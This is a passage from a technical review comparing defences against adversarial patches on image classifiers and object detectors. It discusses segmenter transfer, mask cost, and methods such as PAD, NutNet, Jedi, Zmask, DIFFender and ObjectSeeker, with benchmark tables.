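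A developer can avoid this problem without retraining by extending the list, but this leads to larger masks when the segmenter makes a mistake. The developer also has to know that the limit exists, and the output doesn't distinguish an image with an oversized patch from an image with none.

PatchZero is less rigid because it trains on patches of random size and doesn't assume a shape. Xu and colleagues say its performance doesn't depend strongly on patch size, apart from the loss caused by hiding more of the picture. They don't report an ImageNet test that varies only patch size.

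The infrared paper tests Segment and Complete against patches of different sizes, running it before an image classifier called Inception-v3. The classifier had labelled all the test images correctly before the attack. The table gives accuracy under attack for patches of increasing area.

| Patch area | No defence | Segment and Complete | DIFFender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 64.3% | 81.8% | 86.1% |
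| 1% | 50.8% | 83.8% | 87.3% |
| 5% | 0.0% | 84.2% | 88.3% |
| 10% | 0.0% | 60.9% | 70.5% |
| 15% | 0.0% | 34.8% | 56.6% |

Segment and Complete did best at a patch size of 5%, close to the 4% used in its original training, and lost 49 points between 5% and 15%. Some of that loss has nothing to do with training, since a larger patch hides more of the object. DIFFender, which repaints the hidden area, still lost 32 points over the same range. There is no score with perfect masks at each patch size, so we can't tell how much of Segment and Complete's additional loss of 17 or 18 points comes from poorer masks and how much from the lack of repainting.

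In Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, defences generally located larger patches more accurately, but the protected detectors found fewer people when the patches were larger. A large patch is easier to see, but it also covers more of the person wearing it.

### What a mask costs in each task

Even a segmenter that found every patch perfectly would not be equally useful everywhere, because erasing part of an image harms some tasks more than others. Xu and colleagues' perfect-mask scores measure this cost directly. The table gives accuracy for three classification datasets under PGD attack. UCF101 contains short videos of people performing 101 kinds of action. The last column is the share of the possible recovery that PatchZero achieved, which is

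$$R = \frac{S_{\text{defended}} - S_{\text{attacked}}}{S_{\text{perfect mask}} - S_{\text{attacked}}}$$

where each *S* is a score.

| Dataset and patch area | Clean | Attacked | Perfect mask | PatchZero, adaptive attack | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 2% | 81.62% | 14.35% | 81.42% | 55.46% | 61% |
| RESISC-45, 9% | 92.9% | 3.0% | 87.8% | 81.2% | 92% |
| UCF101, 5% | 94.55% | 8.42% | 91.58% | 81.68% | 88% |
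| UCF101, 10% | 94.55% | 3.96% | 93.07% | 82.67% | 88% |

A perfect mask lowered performance by 0.2 points on ImageNet, 5.1 on RESISC-45 and 3.0 on UCF101 with the smaller patch. On PASCAL VOC, a detection task, it lowered AP by 6.2 points. Patch size varies along with the task, so the task alone may not explain these differences. A 9% patch on ImageNet would surely have caused a drop of more than 0.2 points.

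The video figures are also imprecise. Xu and colleagues tested only 202 videos because attacks on video take so much computation, so each video is worth about half a percentage point. The perfect mask reduced the number of correctly classified videos by six at the 5% patch size and by three at the 10% size. Covering twice the area can't really do less harm, so the difference is probably due to where the patches happened to land. The attack also used only 20 steps, compared with 100 for the other datasets, which may have made PatchZero's recovery on video look better than it would against a longer attack.

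The task is likely to matter because a detector needs more of the image than a classifier does. A classifier needs only enough of the object to recognise it, and most ImageNet photographs show one main object that is much larger than a 2% patch. A detector has to find every object, including small ones that a mask can cover completely, and draw each box accurately. If the mask hides someone's legs, the detector may still find the person but draw the box too short. The PASCAL VOC scores fit this explanation, because a perfect mask lowered AP by 10% at an IoU threshold of 0.5 and by 16% at the stricter threshold of 0.75.

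Labelling every pixel of a scene should be even harder to protect by masking, because the network must predict a label for each masked pixel from its surroundings. In the street-scene tests, patches made against convolutional networks mostly affected the labels near the patch. Masking can restore few correct labels when the damage is confined to a small area and the defence erases much of it.

The cost of a mask also determines how cautious the segmenter should be. Suppose that it gives a region the size of a patch a probability *p* of being one. Covering the region gives the perfect-mask score whether or not a patch was there. Leaving it gives the attacked score if there was a patch and the clean score if there wasn't. Covering is therefore the better choice on average when

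$$p > \frac{S_{\text{clean}} - S_{\text{perfect mask}}}{S_{\text{clean}} - S_{\text{attacked}}}$$

With the figures above, the right side is 0.3% for ImageNet, 3% for UCF101 with 5% patches, 6% for RESISC-45 and 15% for PASCAL VOC. PatchZero uses a threshold of 50% for all of them. These values aren't directly comparable with PatchZero's threshold, because the formula applies to whole regions and requires accurate probabilities, while PatchZero classifies each pixel. Its segmenter also trained on data in which half the images contained a patch, so it may overestimate the probability when patches are rare. But the best threshold depends on how much harm a mask does and how much harm a patch does, and both vary between settings. A developer who moved a segmenter from ImageNet photographs to a detector would need to reset the threshold even if the network recognised patches equally well in both.

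The segmenter's accuracy followed a different pattern from the loss caused by masking itself. On ImageNet, masking caused the smallest loss, but *R* was also the lowest, at 61%, because the segmenter left enough of the patches exposed to cause 26 points of avoidable loss. On RESISC-45, masking caused more loss, but the segmenter recovered 92% of what was possible. The same method, with a new segmenter for each dataset, gave quite different results. Varied images seem to make patches harder to find, as Xu and colleagues suggest, whereas masking large patches causes more loss.

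PatchZero still did well against the alternatives Xu and colleagues tried. On ImageNet under non-adaptive PGD attack, it kept 75.60% accuracy, compared with 64.30% for PatchCleanser and 49.41% for PatchGuard, two certified defences that require the patch size in advance. For video, the only alternative tested was compression. Under adaptive attack, it kept 21.29% accuracy with the smaller patch and 6.44% with the larger one.

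### The experiment that is missing

No known study trains a patch segmenter for one task and tests the same weights on another. The closest is the test of Segment and Complete, which Liu and colleagues designed for detection, in front of the classifier Inception-v3. It is unclear whether this test used the original segmenter, trained on COCO, or a new one trained on ImageNet. If it used the original weights, the 84.2% accuracy with 5% patches would be good evidence that a segmenter can move from detection to classification, at least between two collections of everyday photographs. Otherwise, the result again shows only that the method transfers.

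PatchZero's test on Dynamic APRICOT is also hard to interpret. Xu and colleagues say that the segmenter was trained only on square patches, but they don't name the images or the base model used in its training. The test could have involved both new images and new shapes, or only new shapes.

A direct test would keep the photographs the same and change the task. COCO suits this because its labels give both the objects in each picture and their positions. An experimenter could use them to train a classifier that reports which objects are present and a detector that locates them, both built on the same ResNet-50. The experimenter would then attack each model with patches of the same size, in the same places and with the same number of steps, and train one segmenter on each set of patches.

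Testing both segmenters in front of both models gives four results. These should be compared using *R* instead of raw scores, because *R* corrects for the different scales of accuracy and AP and for the fact that masking lowers detection scores more. If the detection segmenter recovered 90% of the possible improvement for the detector and the classification segmenter recovered 70%, the 20-point gap would measure how much the training task matters. Repeating the training several times with different random starting weights would show whether a gap that large could arise by chance.

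A third segmenter, trained only by self adversarial training, would help test whether the base model's loss causes the coupling. No base model affects this segmenter's patches, so if that loss is the cause, it should do about equally well in front of both models. Liu and colleagues always began with ready-made patches from a detector, so they never tested such a segmenter.

The experimenter could then keep detection as the task and move the segmenters from COCO to xView. Comparing the two losses would show whether the task or the type of image matters more. Existing results suggest that the type of image matters more, but they come from different defences, patches and measures. The experiment would also need adaptive attacks, because two segmenters that perform equally well on ordinary patches may differ when an attacker tries to evade them. Most of the computation would go into making the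 patches, since a small U-Net trains quickly.

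## Which methods avoid learning from example patches, and what do they cost?

In *I Don't Know You, But I Can Catch You*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues, who developed NutNet, argue that training a segmenter on attacked images ties it closely to one task. They refer to an experiment in which a model trained on one type of patch did badly on others, but the section they cite contains only speed tests. Their best evidence is the uneven performance of Segment and Complete in their own comparison, where it lowered AP for people from 75.8% to 60.0% against one patch on Faster R-CNN.

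Some defences that don't learn from attacks tell a patch from the scene by a property that patches should share, and others use a model of ordinary images. ObjectSeeker covers large parts of the image in turn, without looking for the patch.

### PAD: regions that don't fit the scene

*PAD*, by Jing, Wang and colleagues, uses the fact that an attacker makes the patch separately from the photograph. The surroundings should therefore reveal little about the patch's content, and the patch should differ from them in image quality. Without any training, PAD makes a heat map for each property, combines the two and uses the Segment Anything Model to find exact outlines.

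The first map uses mutual information, which measures how much one region reveals about another:

$$I(A;B) = H(A) - H(A \mid B)$$

Here *H*(*A*) is the uncertainty about the pixel values in window *A*, and *H*(*A*|*B*) is the uncertainty remaining once window *B* is known. PAD slides a window across the image and, at each position, averages the mutual information between that window and the ones above, below, left and right of it.

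By this reasoning, a patch should have a low value. However, PAD's later steps keep the high values, and Jing and colleagues don't describe inverting the map. They may invert it in their code, or small windows may give misleading estimates. For example, two 16×16 windows of unrelated random noise with 256 grey levels have a true value of zero, but almost every pair of matching pixels is unique, so counting pairs gives an estimate of about 6 bits. Two plain grey windows give zero. If PAD applies the formula as printed, its first map may mostly highlight busy texture.

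The second map uses JPEG compression, which splits an image into frequencies and rounds the strength of each one to a multiple of some step. With a step of 10, a strength of 37 becomes 40. Compressing the image again with the same step leaves 40 unchanged, but a newly pasted patch still contains values like 37, which do change. PAD recompresses the image at several quality settings and measures the change at each pixel:

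$$D(x,y,Q) = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c}\big[f(x,y,i) - f_Q(x,y,i)\big]^2$$

where *f* is the image, *f*<sub>Q</sub> is the version recompressed at quality *Q*, and *c* is the number of colour channels. When *Q* is close to the photograph's original quality, the scene changes least and the patch stands out.

PAD gives the two maps equal weight and keeps the 20% of pixels with the highest combined values, even when the image has no patch. Jing and colleagues call this threshold adaptive because the cut-off value changes with the image. On a clean image, PAD relies on the kept pixels being scattered enough for a clean-up step to erase them as isolated dots. The Segment Anything Model then outlines every region in the image, and PAD blacks out any region with more than half of its area in the cleaned map.

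This procedure may explain why PAD masked people in the benchmark's photographs of printed patches. Someone in patterned clothes against a plain wall could make up much of the highest fifth, and the segmentation model would then outline the whole person. Recompression also helps less with a printed patch, because the camera captures and compresses it with the rest of the scene.

Losing the recompression map matters because, on digital patches, recompression alone works almost as well as recompression and mutual information combined. Averaged over five patches on YOLOv8n, recompression alone gave 84.0% mAP, mutual information alone 78.6%, and both together 84.4%. Jing and colleagues say that mutual information works better than recompression on printed patches.

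They compared PAD with other defences on the INRIA photographs of people. The table averages their Faster R-CNN results by type of patch.

| Patch type | No defence | Segment and Complete | Jedi | ObjectSeeker | PAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (2 patches) | 28.2% | 96.2% | 94.2% | 28.3% | 96.3% |
| Printable (3 patches) | 55.9% | 82.7% | 63.0% | 54.2% | 87.1% |
| Naturalistic (6 patches) | 65.2% | 66.4% | 67.5% | 58.9% | 83.5% |

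Segment and Complete, which was trained on noise patches, matched PAD on those but hardly helped with naturalistic patches. PAD's results also varied between naturalistic designs. It covered at least half of the patch in 31% of cases for one design and 81% for another.

On the APRICOT photographs, PAD reduced the targeted attack success rate to 2.27%, which would be three successes in 132 photographs. Segment and Complete also let through three attacks, but unlike PAD, it was trained on APRICOT.

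PAD's main drawback is that it is slow. It took about 30 seconds per image in the benchmark, where Zheng and colleagues used a large version of the Segment Anything Model. Jing and colleagues say that any pre-trained model with similar abilities could replace Segment Anything, so a smaller one might make PAD faster.

### NutNet: a model of clean images

NutNet is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. If the network can rebuild only ordinary images, a large error in the rebuilt image should indicate a patch. But Lin and colleagues explain that an autoencoder trained only on clean images may learn to copy any input, including patches. They address this in two ways.

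The first is image splitting. NutNet cuts a 416×416 image into 1,024 blocks of 13×13 pixels and processes each one separately. A patch that takes up little of the image can fill several blocks, which makes it much easier to distinguish from the scene. Lin and colleagues chose the block size after finding that effective patches in earlier attacks were usually at least a thirtieth of the image's height. Processing small blocks also allows a small network. NutNet has about 5,000 weights, while Lin and colleagues put Segment and Complete's U-Net at over a million.

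The second is destructive training, which deliberately spoils the network's ability to rebuild anything unusual. Lin and colleagues paste blocks of random noise, stretched and scaled in different ways, onto clean images. They then train the autoencoder 𝓔 to minimise

$$\text{Dist}\big(x, \mathcal{E}(x)\big) + \big|\mu\big(\mathcal{E}(H(x,t))\big)\big| + \text{Dist}\big(\sigma^2(\mathcal{E}(H(x,t))),\, 1\big)$$

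Dist measures the difference between its two inputs, *H* pastes noise *t* onto the clean image *x*, and μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the output. The first term rewards rebuilding clean images accurately. The other two push the output for altered images towards noise with a mean of zero and a variance of one. The published formula omits the absolute value around μ, but without it, training could keep lowering the loss by making μ more negative.

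NutNet therefore trains on artificial patches, although none come from an attack. Lin and colleagues got similar results with a different noise distribution, which suggests that the exact pattern isn't important.

NutNet builds its mask by selecting blocks with a high average error, then masking only the badly rebuilt pixels within them. On YOLOv3, this gave 83.7% AP against AdvPatch. Masking whole blocks gave 76.3% because it hid too much of the scene, and using the pixel test alone gave 68.7% because it left specks of masking across the image.

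### How much of the patch NutNet removes

Lin and colleagues also replaced each patch with a grey square of the same size, which approximates a perfect mask. On YOLOv2, AP was 32.7% under attack, 76.2% with NutNet and 79.8% with the grey square, so NutNet recovered about 92% as much of the lost AP as the grey square did. With patches twice as tall, AP was 34.4% with NutNet and 33.4% with the grey square, so the remaining loss came from people being hidden behind the patches.

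In a test with resized and rotated patches, NutNet's masks covered 97% of the patch area, compared with 53% for Segment and Complete and 39% for Jedi. This measure ignores any background the masks cover. In the benchmark, NutNet's overlap score for AdvPatch patches, which is lower when the mask covers background, was only about 21%. If NutNet covered 97% of the patch there too, it must also have masked an area of background more than three times the size of the patch.

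Lin and colleagues argue that the few patch pixels NutNet misses can do little harm. When they covered a random half of a patch's pixels, YOLOv2's AP rose from 21.8% to 72.2%. However, covering random pixels breaks up the whole pattern, so the result may not hold against an adaptive attacker who can choose which part stays visible, as in the tests of PatchZero.

They also tested printed patches by filming each one for at least 40 seconds. NutNet cut the share of frames in which AdvPatch hid a person from 83.0% to 0.7%. For a patch that imitates a person, it cut the share of frames in which the attack succeeded from 98.7% to 5.6%. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so each test amounts to far fewer independent trials than its number of frames, and these rates are less precise than they look.

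### What NutNet still depends on

NutNet doesn't need example patches, but it depends on the scenes in its clean training images. If those images contain nothing like a particular texture, NutNet may rebuild it badly and mask it. Lin and colleagues don't name their training images, so it is hard to judge how much a new setting would differ from them. On APRICOT, most of NutNet's failures were in dim light, where it left patches unmasked. Lin and colleagues consider these failures acceptable because the patches had largely stopped working in that light.

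NutNet's headline figure of 0.4% for accuracy lost on clean images also depends on the setting. It matches the average loss on INRIA for five of the six detectors tested, excluding DETR, which gained 6.7 points. On COCO, NutNet lowered mAP by an average of 1.2 points across three detectors. In the benchmark, the average loss was 3.3 points.

NutNet's two error thresholds also need tuning, and the best values depend on the attack. The table shows how the lowest and highest settings performed on YOLOv2, whose AP on clean images was 84.7% without a defence. A lower score is better for the appearing attack.

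| Thresholds | Clean images | Hiding attack | Appearing attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 80.0% | 64.8% | 0.0% |
| Highest | 87.7% | 79.4% | 45.7% |

High thresholds hide less of the scene, which helps the detector find real people, but they leave enough of an appearing patch to produce false detections. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect has to compromise on the threshold. Block size involves a similar choice, and the 13-pixel blocks in the main experiments may not have been the best. On YOLOv3, 26-pixel blocks did better in four of six tests, including both on clean images.

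The two sets of speed tests conflict. Lin and colleagues found that NutNet added about 8% to the detector's running time, while Segment and Complete roughly halved its speed. In the benchmark, Segment and Complete was faster than NutNet. In one of Lin and colleagues' own tests, YOLOv2 processed clean images faster with NutNet (31.3 a second) than without it (28.5). Adding a network can't reduce the total work on clean images by that much, so differences of around 8% may be within their measurement error.

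### Jedi: areas of high entropy

Jedi needs no example attacks to find suspicious areas. Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Jedi*, use entropy, which measures how unpredictable the pixel values in a window are:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$$

where *p*<sub>v</sub> is the share of pixels with value *v*. A plain window has an entropy of 0 bits, and one in which 256 values are equally common has 8 bits. Jedi keeps the areas with the highest entropy, and an autoencoder expands these fragments into complete patch regions. The defence then fills those regions using the surrounding pixels.

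The pseudocode for Jedi in *SpaNN* shows that the entropy threshold depends on statistics from clean images. Jedi's autoencoder also needs training data to learn how to complete a patch. Jing and colleagues retuned Jedi for some patches because its default settings worked less well in their tests.

Ordinary scenes also often contain high-entropy areas, such as foliage or gravel, while a smooth patch may have low entropy. On clean COCO images, Lin and colleagues found that Jedi lowered mAP from 38.0% to 21.1% on YOLOv2 and by about seven points on both YOLOv3 and YOLOv4. In their tests, it processed around one image a second.

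Tarchoun and colleagues report that Jedi detects 90% of patches on average. Jing and colleagues found much lower rates. With a 75×75 noise patch, for example, Jedi covered at least half of the patch in only 9% of images, yet it raised the detector's mAP from 52.5% to 94.2%. Covering a smaller part of the patch may have been enough, or Jedi may have weakened the attack in some other way. Jing and colleagues suggest the second explanation for Jedi's result on APRICOT. They think resizing the image for the autoencoder disrupted patches that Jedi had failed to find.

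### Zmask: unusually strong activations

Zmask looks inside a network instead of at the pixels. It compares the activations, the values that the network computes at each layer, with their usual range:

$$z = \frac{a - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here *a* is the activation, and μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation on clean images. An activation with a *z* of 5 is five standard deviations above the mean. Zmask marks the parts of the image that produce such extreme values, on the assumption that a patch must overstimulate the network to override the rest of the scene.

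This ties Zmask to the network whose activations it uses. A developer who changes the network needs new clean statistics, and the new network may respond to patches differently. In the benchmark, Zheng and colleagues found that Zmask raised AP from 28.4% to 77.3% on YOLOv3, but only from 25.8% to 51.0% on RetinaNet. NutNet reached more than 82% on both. Zmask had the lowest average of the nine defences on five of the 11 detectors.

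Zheng and colleagues set up Zmask using the INRIA and COCO test sets, which also supplied the benchmark's photographs. Its statistics for clean images may therefore have matched the benchmark's scenes unusually closely, and it could perform worse on unfamiliar scenes.

### DIFFender: regions that a diffusion model changes

A diffusion model learns to turn noise into realistic pictures. DIFFender adds noise to the input image, has the model restore it, and looks for areas that have changed. The model should restore ordinary areas mostly unchanged but replace an adversarial pattern with something more typical. One text prompt guides the search for the patch and another guides the repair.

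DIFFender depends on the range of images its diffusion model has learned, and its prompts need tuning in advance. The infrared version described earlier tunes them on eight attacked images, so it still needs a few example patches.

The assumption holds poorly for naturalistic patches. In the benchmark, DIFFender lowered AP from 73.5% to 67.5% against GNAP patches, which are dog pictures made by a different image generator. A diffusion model is unlikely to change a realistic dog much, and DIFFender may have damaged useful parts of the scene instead. But Zheng and colleagues had to rebuild DIFFender from incomplete code, so this result may understate the original's performance.

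### The cost on clean images

The benchmark's scores differ greatly between detectors, which the averages don't show. The table shows by how many points each method lowered AP on images without a patch.

| Defence | Average loss | Largest loss | Detector with the largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAD | 1.3 | 5.0 | YOLOv7 |
| Zmask | 1.7 | 2.5 | YOLOv2 |
| NutNet | 3.3 | 8.4 | YOLOv7 |
| Jedi | 4.8 | 7.5 | DDETR |
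| DIFFender | 6.2 | 15.9 | DDETR |

Every detector kept almost all of its accuracy with NAPGuard and with Segment and Complete, which both learn from example patches. Because they are trained to recognize patches, they can leave unusual scenery unmasked. A method that masks anything unusual will mask harmless scenery more often.

PAD's average loss is modest here, but Jing and colleagues measured an even smaller one. In their tests on clean INRIA images, PAD lowered mAP by 0.02 points on Faster R-CNN and 0.34 on YOLOv3, and raised it by 0.45 on YOLOv5. Small masks may reduce these detectors' accuracy less than they reduce YOLOv7's.

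Much of the trade-off comes from deciding how unusual a region must be before the defence masks it. In *Saliuitl Ensemble Salience Guided Recovery of Adversarial Patches against CNNs*, Victorica (2025) identifies fixed thresholds as a shared weakness of empirical defences, whether they measure entropy, semantic consistency or activations. A threshold that suits an image of a quiet street may mask half of a market stall in another. PAD adjusts its threshold for each image but still keeps a fixed proportion of pixels.

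*AntiStyler* aims to reduce both the loss on clean images and the processing time. It masks pixels whose style looks "random", then uses spatial filters to complete the mask and remove noise. Its assumption that patches have a random style, like Jedi's assumption about entropy, could fail on a naturalistic patch, whose style is much less random.

### ObjectSeeker: masking without finding the patch

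ObjectSeeker doesn't need to recognise a patch. It draws vertical and horizontal lines across the image, masks everything on one side of a line, and runs the detector on what remains, repeating this for each side of every line. It then adds the new boxes to those from the original image and filters out duplicates.

If the image contains one patch, any line that doesn't cross the patch leaves it entirely on one side, and masking that side removes it. Thirty evenly spaced vertical lines would divide a 416-pixel-wide image into strips about 13 pixels wide. A 75-pixel-wide patch would cross five or six of the lines, and each of the other lines could separate it from part of the scene.

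This makes a certified guarantee possible. For a given object, the defender checks every position where a patch of the stated size could be. The guarantee holds if, for each position, at least one masked image hides the whole patch and still lets the detector find the object. The masking doesn't depend on the patch's size or shape, but the proof needs limits on the size and number of patches.

The guarantee is hardest to meet when someone wears the patch. Suppose a person is 100 pixels wide, with a 40-pixel patch in the middle of their chest. A vertical line beside the patch leaves a strip of the person at most 30 pixels wide, and a horizontal line above it leaves only the head and shoulders. Even if the detector recognises what is left, it may draw a box around only that part, which would be too small to count as correct at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

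ObjectSeeker works better when the patch is away from objects. Lin and colleagues placed a hiding patch in the corner of COCO images and tested three detectors. On YOLOv4, ObjectSeeker had the highest mAP, at 48.2%, against 44.0% for NutNet and 42.5% without a defence. But on YOLOv2 it lowered mAP from 31.2% to 27.8%, a drop Lin and colleagues attribute to extra false boxes from the masked images.

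ObjectSeeker also can't remove false detections, because it only adds boxes to the original list. When Lin and colleagues attacked YOLOv3 with a patch that imitates a stop sign, AP for the false sign rose from 80.6% without a defence to 98.7% with ObjectSeeker. This limitation may also explain why ObjectSeeker barely changed the results for noise patches in Jing and colleagues' tests, because that attack can also produce false boxes. Those images had a single patch in one corner, which should have been easy to mask.

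Results for ObjectSeeker vary widely between studies. On clean INRIA images with Faster R-CNN, Lin and colleagues measured 41.1% AP, down from 96.1%, while Jing and colleagues measured 96.0%, almost the same as without a defence. The two groups must have set up the method differently, so neither figure reliably shows how much it lowers AP on clean images.

### Certified and empirical masking compared

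Zheng and colleagues used T-SEA patches to compare ObjectSeeker with the empirical defences, which have no such proof. They tested the empirical defences with up to three patches, but ObjectSeeker with only one and two. The table gives average precision (AP) for detecting people.

| Defence | YOLOv3, one patch | YOLOv3, two patches | Faster R-CNN, one patch | Faster R-CNN, two patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
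| None | 32.20% | 29.83% | 43.67% | 41.04% |
| Segment and Complete | 61.92% | 58.51% | 67.35% | 65.62% |
| Ad-YOLO | 71.08% | 67.42% | 73.07% | 69.34% |
| NAPGuard | 87.37% | 85.23% | 85.92% | 84.14% |
| PAD | 86.57% | 80.24% | 84.74% | 81.31% |
| NutNet | 87.42% | 84.04% | 86.12% | 83.57% |
| ObjectSeeker | 69.16% | 68.91% | 71.45% | 71.03% |

When Zheng and colleagues added a second patch, ObjectSeeker lost less than half a point, while PAD lost 6.3 points on YOLOv3 and 3.4 on Faster R-CNN. ObjectSeeker then overtook Ad-YOLO on both detectors, but it remained more than ten points behind NAPGuard, PAD and NutNet in every column.

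A certified score for ObjectSeeker would count only the people that no patch within the stated limits could hide, so it could be much lower than these scores. The empirical defences have no guaranteed minimum, so a better attack might reduce their scores to any level.

ObjectSeeker's guarantee also takes a lot of computation. Zheng and colleagues set the number of lines to 30. If that means 30 in each direction, masking both sides of every line produces 120 images, and the detector has to run on each one. This fits Lin and colleagues' finding that ObjectSeeker reduced speed to about 1% of normal and often took several seconds per image.

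With several patches, the defender has to combine masks. If one patch is to the left of a person and another is to the right, no single line can hide both without hiding the person too. The 120 masks form 7,140 pairs. At 30 milliseconds per detector pass, checking every pair would take about three and a half minutes per image.
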